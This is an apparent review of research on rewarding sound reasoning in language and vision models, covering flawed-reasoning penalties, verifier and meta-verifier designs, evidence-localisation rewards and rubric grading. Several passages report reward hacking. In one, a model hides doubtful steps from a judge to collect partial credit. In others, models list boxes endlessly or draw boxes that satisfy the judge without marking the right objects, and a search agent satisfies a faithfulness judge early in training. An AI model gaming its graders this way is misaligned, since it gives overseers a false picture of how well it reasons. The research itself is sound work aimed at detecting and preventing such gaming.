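|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, correct answer | 1 | +1.29 | +2.12 | +0.38 | +0.71 |
| Flawed, correct answer | 0 | +1.29 | +0.71 | +0.38 | −0.71 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −0.77 | −0.71 | −2.65 | −2.12 |

In the early group the average reward is −0.5, so a flawed answer with a reward of 0 is above average and becomes more likely. In the later group the average is +0.5, so the same kind of answer becomes less likely. With an answer reward alone, it would have become more likely in both groups.

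The general condition is easy to derive. A sound rollout earns λ more than a flawed correct one, and a wrong rollout earns 2 − λ less. If α is the share of sound rollouts and β the share of wrong ones, the flawed answer is below average when λα exceeds (2 − λ)β, that is, when

α / β > 2/λ − 1

With λ = 1, the sign changes once sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones. The number of flawed answers drops out of the condition.

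Ding and colleagues want to reward correct answers with flawed reasoning early in training. They found that flawed reasoning was most common among the correct answers to questions the model usually got wrong. They regard such answers as stepping stones, because rewarding them gives some positive signal to a model that can't yet solve the problem properly. In a preliminary trial, they treated these answers as completely wrong from the start, which corresponds to λ = 2. Scores on the 2024 AIME competition ended well above those from ordinary training but rose more slowly at first.

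The case for leniency is weaker than this suggests. Ding and colleagues varied the point at which the sign changes for flawed correct answers in their 7-billion-parameter model, and the earliest change gave the best result. Performance was 32.1 without a penalty (λ = 0), 34.6 when sound rollouts had to outnumber wrong ones two to one (λ = 2/3), 36.8 with the default (λ = 1), and 39.6 when sound rollouts needed to be only half as numerous as wrong ones (λ = 4/3), with the λ values derived from the formula. At λ = 4/3, a flawed correct answer earns −1/3. Ding and colleagues call their penalty "parameter-free", but these results show that its size matters.

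They also argue that the penalty steadies training. Once sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one, the penalty increases the standard deviation σ, and they infer that updates become smaller. In the later group above, σ rises from 0.66 to 0.71. But the sound rollouts' advantage also rises, from 0.38 to 0.71, because the penalty lowers the average reward, which outweighs the rise in σ. If training is steadier, the larger σ can't be the whole explanation.

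A more serious limit is that the penalty can't change the sign of a faulty shortcut's advantage on a question the model never solves soundly. If seven rollouts reach the right answer by the same shortcut and the eighth is wrong, the shortcut gets an advantage of +0.38, the same as under the answer reward. If all eight use the shortcut, every advantage is zero. The penalty can teach a model to prefer a sound method it already uses sometimes, but it doesn't help the model find one.

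### Effects on answers and on reasoning

Before reinforcement learning, 20% to 40% of correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The share stayed near 30% while Ding and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way, without the penalty. Among their sorted questions, flawed reasoning was much rarer on problems that the model usually solved, but getting more answers right during training did not by itself produce a similar decline.

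In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty. The table gives accuracy on six benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Benchmark | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 85.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6 | 33.6 |
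| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 | 53.1 |

The gains are modest but consistent. The model solved about one more problem on AIME, which has 30 problems a year. It also improved at programming, although it trained only on mathematics. Its responses did not get longer, and the judge added less than 20% to the training time.

The reasoner did less well when the researchers replaced their trained judge with the over-critical model they had started from. A judge that finds errors in sound solutions takes reward away from them, which can undo part of the benefit.

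They measured the reasoning by having Qwen3-32B search correct answers for flaws and having people read 20 correct answers from each model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Flawed according to Qwen3-32B, without and with penalty | Flawed according to people, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% and 7.1% | 4 and 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% and 1.7% | 1 and 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% and 42.0% | 10 and 7 of 20 |

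The automatic figures for AIME show a large improvement, but Qwen3-32B, which produced them, also labelled the judge's training data. A reasoner that had learned to avoid the flaws this family of judges detects would get the same figures. The only independent evidence is a manual check, which found fewer flawed responses with the penalty on all three benchmarks. The combined totals were 15 of 60 without the penalty and 9 of 60 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

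The penalty had the least effect on GPQA-Diamond, the benchmark where guessing works best. For each model, more than 40% of the correct answers there had flawed reasoning behind them. The reasoners trained on mathematics problems and not on multiple-choice questions, so the result tests whether a habit learned on one carries over to the other. Ding and colleagues consider multiple-choice tasks a promising place to apply the penalty directly.

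The penalty may also discourage useful self-correction, where a rollout contains a mistake and then fixes it. Ding and colleagues say that an answer which depends heavily on such long detours could also count as flawed, and they welcome their model's move towards shorter, direct solutions. Shorter solutions take less compute, but a reader may learn more from a visible correction than from a solution that never shows where the model was uncertain.

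### When partial credit taught the model to skip steps

Before settling on a single penalty, Ding and colleagues tried a finer reward for the reasoner. It scored each solution by the proportion of steps that came before the first error the judge found. A ten-step solution with a mistake in step 8 would score 0.7. But if the reasoner skipped step 8 and the judge didn't flag the gap, the solution would score 1.

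The model learned to write only the steps it was very confident in and skip the rest. It improved faster than the baseline at first, then stopped improving. The reward was supposed to encourage careful derivations, but it produced the abrupt jumps to a result that the researchers had set out to remove.

Ding and colleagues blame the detail of the reward, which gives a model more ways to raise its score without reasoning better. The single penalty is coarser, but a model can still raise its reward from 0 to 1 by hiding its only doubtful step from the judge. The method's protection against this is that the judge may treat a missing step as a fault, and that a solution that skips difficult steps will often end in the wrong answer.

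Other researchers have had trouble with partial credit. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes an attempt to train a 4-billion-parameter model to recover from errors planted in its reasoning. An early run in which a judge gave partial credit for preliminary steps reached 31% accuracy, against 34% for a run with only the answer reward. The researchers dropped the judge, though a three-point gap between one pair of runs is weak evidence.

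A signal that locates errors well can still be a poor reward for training. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic on expert solutions, without labels for individual steps. It locates reasoning failures with up to 86.1% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with such critics as the reward, solved 85.8% of school mathematics problems when the critic scored only the end of each solution, but 38.4% when it scored every token. The critic also learns to treat a solution as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's, so a lucky guess counts as a positive example.

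### Comparing critiques with human ones

Some judging tasks have no faulty step to locate. When a model picks the better of two responses, the useful part of its reasoning is the critique that justifies the choice. Wang and colleagues, whose figures on right choices with flawed critiques appear in the previous section, therefore reward critiques that resemble human ones.

Another model extracts the core arguments from both critiques and calculates F1, which combines the share of the judge's points that match the human's with the share of the human's points that the judge covers. If F1 is above 0.5, the critique counts as good. The reward is

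- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the choice is wrong
- 1 if the choice is right but the critique is not good
- 1 + λ if both are good, with λ between 0 and 1

Suppose a human critic makes three points. A judge that makes four points, two of which match the human's, has an F1 of 0.57 and gets the bonus. A second judge makes ten points, including all three of the human's, but gets no bonus because its F1 is 0.46. If the reward had counted only coverage of the human's points, as in Wang and colleagues' early experiments, the second judge would have received full marks.

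This design avoids the asymmetry in the *FAPO* judge's reward. In Wang and colleagues' task, one response is always better, so the judge needs a reason for either verdict, and the reward can depend on whether that reason is sound. But a judge that guesses correctly and writes a worthless critique still earns the basic reward of 1 and misses only the bonus.

The critique reward improved the judge's verdicts as well as its explanations. Over seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% without the critique reward and 63.4% with it. (Both figures are averages of the individual scores; the paper reports the second as 64.8%, which does not match those scores.) Rewarding good critiques even when the choice was wrong gave 62.8%, and critique quality stopped rising late in training.

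The judge's critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained on choices alone. They included "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. These differences could be merely stylistic, so a better test is whether the critiques help improve responses. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise responses using only the critiques as guidance. On a programming benchmark, 87.2% of the revised programs were correct, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from the judge trained on choices alone. On MATH-500, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. The critiques evidently contained more usable information, particularly about code.

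Most preference data has no human critiques. When Wang and colleagues used the critique reward only where a human critique existed, the judge did worse than one trained on choices alone, perhaps because the two parts of the data gave conflicting signals. They solved this by training another model to predict the reward for examples without human critiques. This model stayed accurate when they kept updating it, but a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's writing changed during training. Ding and colleagues keep their judge fixed while the reasoner trains, so the judge could become less accurate in the same way.

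### Checking that the reported faults exist

A judge can also give the right score for a reason it has made up. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, met this problem when they trained a judge of mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. It lists the faults in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with fatal errors. Their first reward compared this score with one from a human expert:

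R_score = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

It ignored the list of faults. A verifier could give a bad proof a low score, invent the reasons and still earn full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score, and rates the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward became a product:

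R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. This design is stricter than the other two because it multiplies the rewards. If every fault the judge reports is invented, R_meta is 0 and the judge earns nothing, even if its score is right. In *FAPO*, by contrast, a judge that calls a ten-step solution flawed and names a step nine places away from the error still earns 0.1, well above the −1 for a wrong verdict.

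Adding the second judge, the meta-verifier, raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both the quality figures and the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly. In this case the extra reward improved the explanations but not the accuracy of the verdicts, whereas Wang and colleagues' critique reward improved both.

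The check has the same gap as the location term in *FAPO*. Shao and colleagues instruct the meta-verifier to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. Suppose that half of the proofs are perfect and half are fatally flawed. A verifier that always reports an invented fatal fault averages 0.5 under the first reward and 0 under the second, while one that always reports a perfect proof averages 0.5 under both.

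Leaving the gap makes practical sense because a judge can check a reported fault by examining one passage, but must examine the whole proof to confirm that it has no faults. Shao and colleagues found the first task easier for models to learn. They make up for the gap outside the reward, when they label new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier votes on every analysis that reports a fault. A proof gets a low score if the vote confirms enough of the harshest analyses, and a score of 1 only if no analysis turns up a genuine fault. Other cases go to human experts or are left out. If one analysis catches a subtle error 10% of the time, 64 independent ones would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time, though one model's analyses are unlikely to be fully independent.

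In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers also retrained the verifier in each round on proofs from the latest version of the model, which kept it from falling behind, the problem Wang and colleagues observed.

They use the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. When asked to assess its own work, this model had tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them. Its reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the model's assessment of it. The assessment counts only if it scores the proof accurately and the faults it reports are real. A fatally flawed proof earns 0 if the model calls it perfect, and 0.24 if the model admits the failure and identifies the faults. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Unlike a reward for the answer alone, this one lets a model gain by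 admitting that it can't solve a problem.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The model found the proofs through a large search, in which it kept 64 candidates for each problem, checked each one 64 times and revised them for up to 16 rounds. The results therefore show that the whole system produces sound proofs, but not how much checking the verifier's reasons contributed.

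## Rewarding a model for pointing to its evidence

Developers can reward a judge for identifying the faulty step in a solution, or a model for showing where it found its answer. The model might draw a box around an object in an image, give the time of an event in a video or cite a passage in a document. With this localisation term in the reward, a lucky guess without evidence earns less than an answer with the right evidence.

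### Measuring overlap

The usual score for a box, the shared area divided by the total area covered, is called intersection over union (IoU). Suppose an annotated box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so

IoU = 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67

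Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. The same formula works for time intervals. If an event lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model predicts seconds 15 to 25, the two overlap for 5 seconds and together cover 15, so the IoU is 0.33.

Many questions involve several objects. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* presents a model called TreeVGR, which writes the coordinates of its boxes in its reasoning. Its reward is

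R = answer + format + ½ (recall + precision)

The answer and format rewards are each 0 or 1. Each annotated box is scored by its highest IoU with any of the model's boxes, and recall is the average of these scores. Precision is the average over the model's boxes, each scored by its highest IoU with any annotated box. If there are two annotated objects and the model draws a single box, which has an IoU of 0.8 with one object and 0 with the other, recall is 0.4, precision is 0.8 and the location reward is their average, 0.6.

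### What a blind guess loses

A model is much less likely to guess the location of a small object than to guess the right option out of four. In TreeBench, the benchmark that accompanies TreeVGR, the relevant objects fill about 3% of the image on average. A model could make sure its box contains the object by drawing it around the whole image, but the box's IoU would then equal the object's share of the image, about 0.03.

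Suppose four rollouts all have the right format. One answers correctly with an accurate box (IoU 0.8), one guesses correctly and boxes the whole image, one gives a wrong answer with an accurate box, and one gets both wrong. Their rewards are 2.8, 2.03, 1.8 and 1.03. The correct guess has an advantage of +0.18, compared with +1 under the answer reward. Training still makes it more likely, as happened with the lucky guess about the cups, but by much less.

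A model can draw an accurate box without using that region to answer. Some systems crop and enlarge the region that the model names and feed it back as a new image. TreeVGR only writes the box's coordinates as text, so it can locate an object correctly and then answer from general knowledge. The TreeVGR paper shows one case where the box was accurate but the model's knowledge from text outweighed its attention to the image.

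A model can also answer correctly without seeing the evidence. The TreeBench researchers masked every relevant object and tested six models again. Accuracy fell from 37–55% to 29–34%, only slightly above the 28.6% that a model would score by always choosing option A. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model from which the researchers trained TreeVGR, dropped the least, from 37.0% to 31.8%, so most of its correct answers on this benchmark evidently didn't require seeing the relevant objects.

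### Better boxes and better answers

The researchers first trained the model on about 35,000 worked examples with boxes, then applied different rewards. The table shows the results on TreeBench.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Overlap (mean IoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 39.0 | 23.4 |
| Answer and format rewards | 38.0 | 27.2 |
| Same, plus recall | 0.0 | 78.3 |
| Same, plus precision | 45.4 | 20.6 |
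| Same, plus both | 50.4 | 44.0 |

Rewarding only the answer did not improve results on this benchmark. Adding the full location reward raised accuracy by 12.4 points, or about 50 of the 405 questions, which is strong evidence that rewarding location can improve answers. When the location reward measured only recall, the model listed box after box to cover every possible region and never reached an answer.

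In the precision row, accuracy rose by more than seven points although overlap fell, so better overlap can't be the whole reason for the gain. The overlap score appears to depend mainly on how many of the annotated objects the model finds, since listing boxes raised it so much. A model that marks one useful object and ignores the rest could therefore answer well but get a low overlap score.

Another experiment suggests that the model learned more than where to look. When the researchers supplied the correct boxes to the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy rose from 37.0% to 43.7%, still well below the trained model's 50.4%. The benefit depended on the type of question. Overlap correlated strongly with accuracy on questions about what an object looks like, but only weakly on questions that required further inference. On questions about how a scene looks from another viewpoint, training raised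 accuracy only from 20.0% to 22.4%.

These experiments measured accuracy and overlap but did not report how often correct answers came with misplaced boxes. A model with better boxes can also still fail in other ways. Kancheti and colleagues later found that TreeVGR's reasoning contradicted its answer in 26% of responses.

### Where the reference boxes come from

TreeVGR's reinforcement learning used 37,000 questions with annotated boxes, which are expensive to produce from scratch. *SpatialCORE* (Sultan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates the boxes automatically for questions about spatial relationships. GPT-4o-mini lists the objects mentioned in a question and its options, and a detection model, Grounding DINO, finds them in the image. The researchers checked 262 of these boxes by hand and judged 251 correct. All the errors were among boxes with lower detection confidence, and the reward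 gives such boxes less weight.

Sultan and colleagues also tested how much errors in the boxes matter by removing, relabelling or moving 40% of them before training. Accuracy on OmniSpatial, a benchmark of spatial questions, fell from 48.5% to 46.7%. Ordinary GRPO without any boxes reached 45.9%, so the errors removed about two-thirds of the gain from the location reward. The researchers stress that 46.7% is still well above the untrained model's 43.9%.

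Automatic detection doesn't help when the answer depends on something no box can capture, such as a path, a sequence of events or a relationship. Of 5,643 training questions that involved objects a box could mark, 4,007 received a usable box. For the others, the location reward is zero for every rollout, so guesses get as much reward as before.

The model loses up to 0.3 in reward if it draws no box when a reference box exists. Even so, the location reward alone could not teach the model to draw boxes. When Sultan and colleagues skipped the initial round of training on 1,000 worked examples, the model soon stopped drawing boxes.

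### Linking the location reward to the answer

A model could earn a good living from accurate boxes while getting the answers wrong. *SpatialCORE* therefore reduces the location reward for wrong answers:

R = answer + 0.2 × format + g × location

where g is 1 if the answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. The partial payment keeps some incentive to find the right objects on questions that the model can't yet answer.

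The reduction lowers the reward for a wrong answer in the right format with a location score of 0.8 from 1.0 to 0.44. A correct guess with a location score of 0 earns 1.2 with or without the reduction. The reduction therefore doesn't discourage guessing, and it widens the gap between the guess and the well-located wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.76. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.66 points on one part of OmniSpatial, but the percentages imply that this part has 300 questions, so the difference is only five questions.

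The location score also depends on how sure the model is of its coordinates. The model writes each coordinate digit by digit, and the trainer measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens at each digit. If this uncertainty is H, on a scale from 0 to 1, the match counts with a weight of

0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − H)

A box with an uncertainty of 0.2 has a weight of 0.82, and one with an uncertainty of 0.9 has a weight of 0.19. Removing this weighting lowered the score on the same questions by four points, or 12 answers.

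Training made the model's confidence a better guide to accuracy. The average IoU was 77% in the quarter of boxes with the lowest uncertainty and 36% in the quarter with the highest. Before training, the more certain boxes tended to be less accurate. However, a box with the right label in the wrong place can still receive some reward, because a fifth of each match score depends on the label, and the reward is larger if the model is confident.

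Sultan and colleagues motivate their method with an example in which a model correctly states that a lamp is behind a girl and to her right, but draws boxes that miss both of them. They measure accuracy, overlap and confidence, but don't report how often the model gives correct answers with boxes that miss the evidence, either before or after training.

### When several regions are good evidence

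In *SER*, Xia, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that IoU is a poor reward for video reasoning because it is very sensitive to the exact edges of small objects. Moving a 20-by-20-pixel box by 10 pixels lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.33, while the same shift leaves a 200-by-200-pixel box with 0.90. Early in training, when most boxes are inaccurate, many receive no reward, which gives the model little guidance.

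Their main objection is that overlap with an annotation is not the same as evidence. If a cup stands on a table for a minute, any frame from that minute shows its colour equally well, but the annotation may cover only one of them. The annotation may also mark the wrong object for the question. If the question is what a man is holding, a rough box around his hand is more useful than a perfect box around the man.

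Xia and colleagues therefore replace overlap with a judge. The model makes claims in its reasoning, each of which names an object, a box and a time. The judge, InternVL3-8B, receives the nearest frame with the box drawn on it, an enlarged crop, the question, the model's response and the correct answer. It gives one grade for whether the region is evidence for the answer and another for how well the box fits the object. The grades A to E count as 1, 0.82, 0.55, 0.18 and 0. A claim earns

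ω × relevance × fit, with ω = exp(−d² / 8)

where d is the number of seconds between the claimed time and the nearest frame that the model received. If a claim is two seconds from that frame and gets a B for relevance and an A for fit, it earns 0.61 × 0.82 × 1 = 0.50. Because the grades are multiplied together, a tight box around an irrelevant object earns little or nothing. The factor ω discourages the model from citing moments it never saw, but doesn't measure whether the moment is the right one. The reward averages up to three claims.

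To test the judge, three graduate students from the researchers' laboratory graded 750 boxes. Their grades correlated at 0.71 with the judge's and only 0.17 with IoU. The students used the same criteria as the judge, which favors the judge in this comparison, but 0.17 is low enough to support the objection to IoU.

The effects on the trained model were uneven. The table shows results on V-STAR, a video benchmark with separate questions about what happened, when and where.

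| Weight of evidence reward | Weight of answer reward | Correct answers (%) | Overlap in time (%) | Overlap in space (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.0 | 26.3 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61.6 | 27.9 | 30.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 59.1 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 59.7 | 26.4 | 0.5 |

With the best weights, overlap in space more than doubled, but accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. When Xia and colleagues raised the weight of the evidence reward from 0.5 to 1, overlap in space almost vanished. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model learned to draw boxes that satisfied the judge without marking the right objects. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the answers did not depend much on the model's ability to locate things. This evidence is indirect, because the benchmark scores the boxes the model gives in reply to the "where" question, not those in its reasoning.

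Xia and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical model with IoU in place of the judge, so their results don't establish which reward works better. Their training also still relied on location labels, although the judge itself needs no reference boxes. Only about 13,000 of the 56,000 training examples were general video questions. Most of the others came from datasets for locating things in time or space, and the answer reward used IoU wherever such labels were available.

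Of the studies of images and video, this one comes closest to measuring unsupported correct answers. The trained model answered 61.6% of the "what" questions correctly, but got the answer, time and place all correct in only 18.3% of cases. So about 30% of its correct answers came with the right time and place. When the "where" question came before the "when" question, that share was 12%. Without the same figures for the model before training, we can't tell whether the evidence reward made unsupported answers rarer.

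Xia and colleagues also give an example from a competing model, Open-o3-Video. The model correctly answered that an adult in a gymnastics video was leaning on a chair, which happens in the first 6.5 seconds. But it cited moments around second 30 as evidence, and when asked for the time of the event, it gave a range covering almost the whole clip.

### Rewarding support without a region

Some questions about videos concern what should happen next, so no single frame or object contains the answer. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) studies such questions using first-person videos of everyday tasks. GPT-4.1 judged that a model trained with ordinary GRPO gave reasoning that supported its answer in only 57.9% of responses. In one response, the model suggested moving a golf ball to the tee in its reasoning but answered "hit ball with club".

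Chen and colleagues reward consistency between the reasoning and the answer, rather than asking the model to name a region. They keep a second copy of the model that changes more slowly during training. The trainer gives this copy the video, the question and the reasoning, and records the average probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. The trainer caps this value at 0.95 and compares it with the average for the correct rollouts in the group. A correct rollout gets a bonus of 0.5 unless its value is more than 0.01 below that average.

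Suppose three rollouts are correct and the copy gives their answers probabilities of 0.97, 0.80 and 0.40. After capping, the average is 0.72, so the threshold is 0.71 and only the first two get the bonus. But if only one rollout is correct, it sets the average by itself and always gets the bonus, even if it was a lucky guess on a hard question.

The bonus doesn't test whether the reasoning is grounded in the video either. An invented observation that leads to the right answer can raise that answer's probability as much as a true one. And since the copy also receives the video, it may assign the answer a high probability even when the reasoning adds nothing.

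The full method raised accuracy on the benchmark's hardest level by 6.7 points and consistency by 24.5 points. But Chen and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, and the table shows that removing it accounts for much of the improvement.

| Training | Accuracy, hardest level (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| Without the drift penalty | 51.3 | 70.0 |
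| Same, with a reward if the copy reaches the right answer from the reasoning | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| Same, with the probability bonus | 53.4 | 82.4 |

Removing the penalty accounted for 4.6 points of the 6.7-point gain in accuracy and about half of the gain in consistency. The variant with the most consistent reasoning was less accurate than the model with no consistency reward. Chen and colleagues report consistency for all responses together, not separately for correct answers, so we don't know how many correct answers were unsupported.

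### Evidence in retrieved text

When a model answers from a collection of documents, it points to its evidence with a citation instead of a box. Citations matter most for multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. For example, a model deciding which of two directors was born first can look up one of them, guess the rest and be right half the time. Liu and colleagues give full credit only if the model cites exactly the supporting documents. If two of ten documents are needed, a random pair has a 1 in 45 chance of being the right one.

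A search agent, which writes its own queries, may find useful documents that nobody has annotated. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, a study from Amazon, therefore check the links between the stages of the agent's work. They define three kinds of faithfulness:

- Think–search: the query follows from a gap in knowledge that the preceding reasoning identified.
- Information–think: the reasoning after a search makes valid use of what the search returned.
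- Think–answer: the last piece of reasoning supports the answer.

Agents with similar accuracy differed greatly on these measures. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, Search-R1 and DeSA-7B answered 43.3% and 42.4% of questions correctly, but their information–think scores were 56.4% and 16.0%. Another version of Search-R1, trained with an extra reward for format, wrote only that it needed to find out who had won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then correctly answered "Wilhelm Röntgen" without any reasoning to support it.

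Xu and colleagues trained Search-R1 with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for information–think faithfulness and 0.02 for think–answer faithfulness. They left out think–search faithfulness because it was already high. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the use of retrieved information. It agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. The table gives averages over seven sets of questions.

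| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Information–think (%) | Think–answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Answer and format | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| Answer and information–think | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| Answer and both faithfulness terms | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

The gain in accuracy is small but appears stable, since three further runs with the information–think reward scored between 44.2% and 44.6%. The faithfulness scores are less certain. The same judge supplied the reward and gave the trained models their information–think scores, so some of the increase may reflect this judge's biases. The think–answer score only checks whether the answer appears in the last piece of reasoning, and a model can pass by writing its guess there first. Both scores combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how many correct answers still lacked support.

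The timing of the reward also mattered. When Xu and colleagues applied the information–think reward from the start, the agent scored 76.6% on that measure but answered only 43.3% of questions correctly. They regard this as reward hacking, in which the agent learned to satisfy the judge before it had explored enough ways to search. In the main experiments, they rewarded only correct answers for the first pass through the training data, then phased in the faithfulness rewards over half a pass.

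## Scoring the whole solution for soundness

A citation can show that a fact came from the right document, but most steps in a mathematical solution have no document or image region to cite. They are valid only if they follow from what came before. To reward soundness, developers can have a judge model read the whole solution and give it a single score. Mang and colleagues have the judge grade each solution against a marking scheme specific to that problem. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) uses the judge to rank all the correct solutions to a question against each other.

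### Six kinds of flawed correct answer

Mang and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Outcome, a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained with the answer reward alone. The model wrote four responses to each of 170 mathematics questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning had led to correct answers, and four doctoral students then checked the responses and refined the list.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
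|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 for both | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle step | Solves an equation to get x = −827, then continues with x = 73, the correct value | 21 |
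| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Loses the imaginary part of a number when the question asks only for the real part | 15 |

Some of these flaws damage a solution more than others. A student could repair the division by x with one extra line, but a solution with a miracle step has no derivation of the result to repair. One response can also have several flaws. When asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without explaining where it came from. After wrongly calculating f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, it checked this pair only for n = 1 and declared it the only solution.

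Larger models make the same kinds of mistake. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their small model had sometimes answered correctly but never with sound reasoning, and gave them to four leading 2025 models. People found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose the questions for their difficulty, so these rates are higher than they would be on ordinary problems. Some of o4-mini's apparent flaws may be steps it left out, because its solutions were very short.

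### Do miracle steps come from memory?

Mang and colleagues suspect memorisation because of how the small model did when it answered without reasoning. Its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems whose solutions had other flaws. Blind guessing can't explain either figure, because 64 different whole numbers from 0 to 999 would include the correct answer only 6.4% of the time.

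An informed estimate is harder to rule out. For one AIME problem from 2024, whose answer is 809, the candidates included 1012, 675, 1350, 506, 1518, 404, 809 and 810. All of these are close to simple fractions of 2024, such as a half, a third or two fifths. The model may have taken the year from the question and tried plausible fractions of it, which would not require remembering the answer. Mang and colleagues reply that such estimates should work less well on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or functions, yet the model recalled about as many answers there.

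The comparison between 83% and 63% may also involve few cases. If it uses the 21 miracle steps in the table, the difference is about four problems. The researchers describe the link with memorisation as a correlation. The source of the answer matters less for training, because an answer reward reinforces a shortcut whether the model remembered the answer or estimated it.

### A marking scheme for each problem

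For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric worth 10 points. Its instructions include a sample rubric for proving that four points form a square, which gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for calculating the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion from them. Each criterion must describe something a marker can observe, such as writing the distance formula correctly, and must not favor one method over another. Some criteria target the six kinds of flaw. For instance, a rubric requires an explicit link between consecutive steps to catch miracle steps. Mang and colleagues discarded problems for which Gemini's own answer differed from the reference.

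Gemini then marked a range of solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to reproduce its marks. This small judge, the Rubric Reward Model, reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, writes an analysis and gives a whole-number score s from 0 to 10. The reward for the reasoning model is

R = s / 10

The rubric reward replaces the answer reward instead of adding to it. Suppose the judge gives 10 to a sound solution, 8 to a careful one with an error in its last line and 4 to one that reaches the correct answer by a miracle step. Their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0.4, whereas an answer reward would have given them 1, 0 and 1. A correct answer earns only the points the rubric gives it. Mang and colleagues also trained a model on three quarters rubric reward and one quarter answer reward, but they report only the length of its responses.

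The small judge was better than two alternatives at recognising flawed solutions with correct answers. Its F1 was 0.69 when any score below full marks counted as "flawed". Qwen3-4B, given only a description of the six kinds of flaw, reached 0.55, and a process reward model reached 0.38. But 17.6% of the solutions to which the rubric judge gave full marks were flawed, and its scores provide no training signal for improving those.

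Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics, because only the rubric judge had learned from Gemini's marks. Having Gemini score solutions directly, step by step, would have taken about 200 calls per problem instead of one. *AutoRubric* (2026) avoids the need for a stronger teacher by building each rubric from steps that recur in the model's own successful solutions, and combines the rubric reward with the answer reward. This is cheaper, but a shortcut shared by most of those solutions could become part of the rubric.

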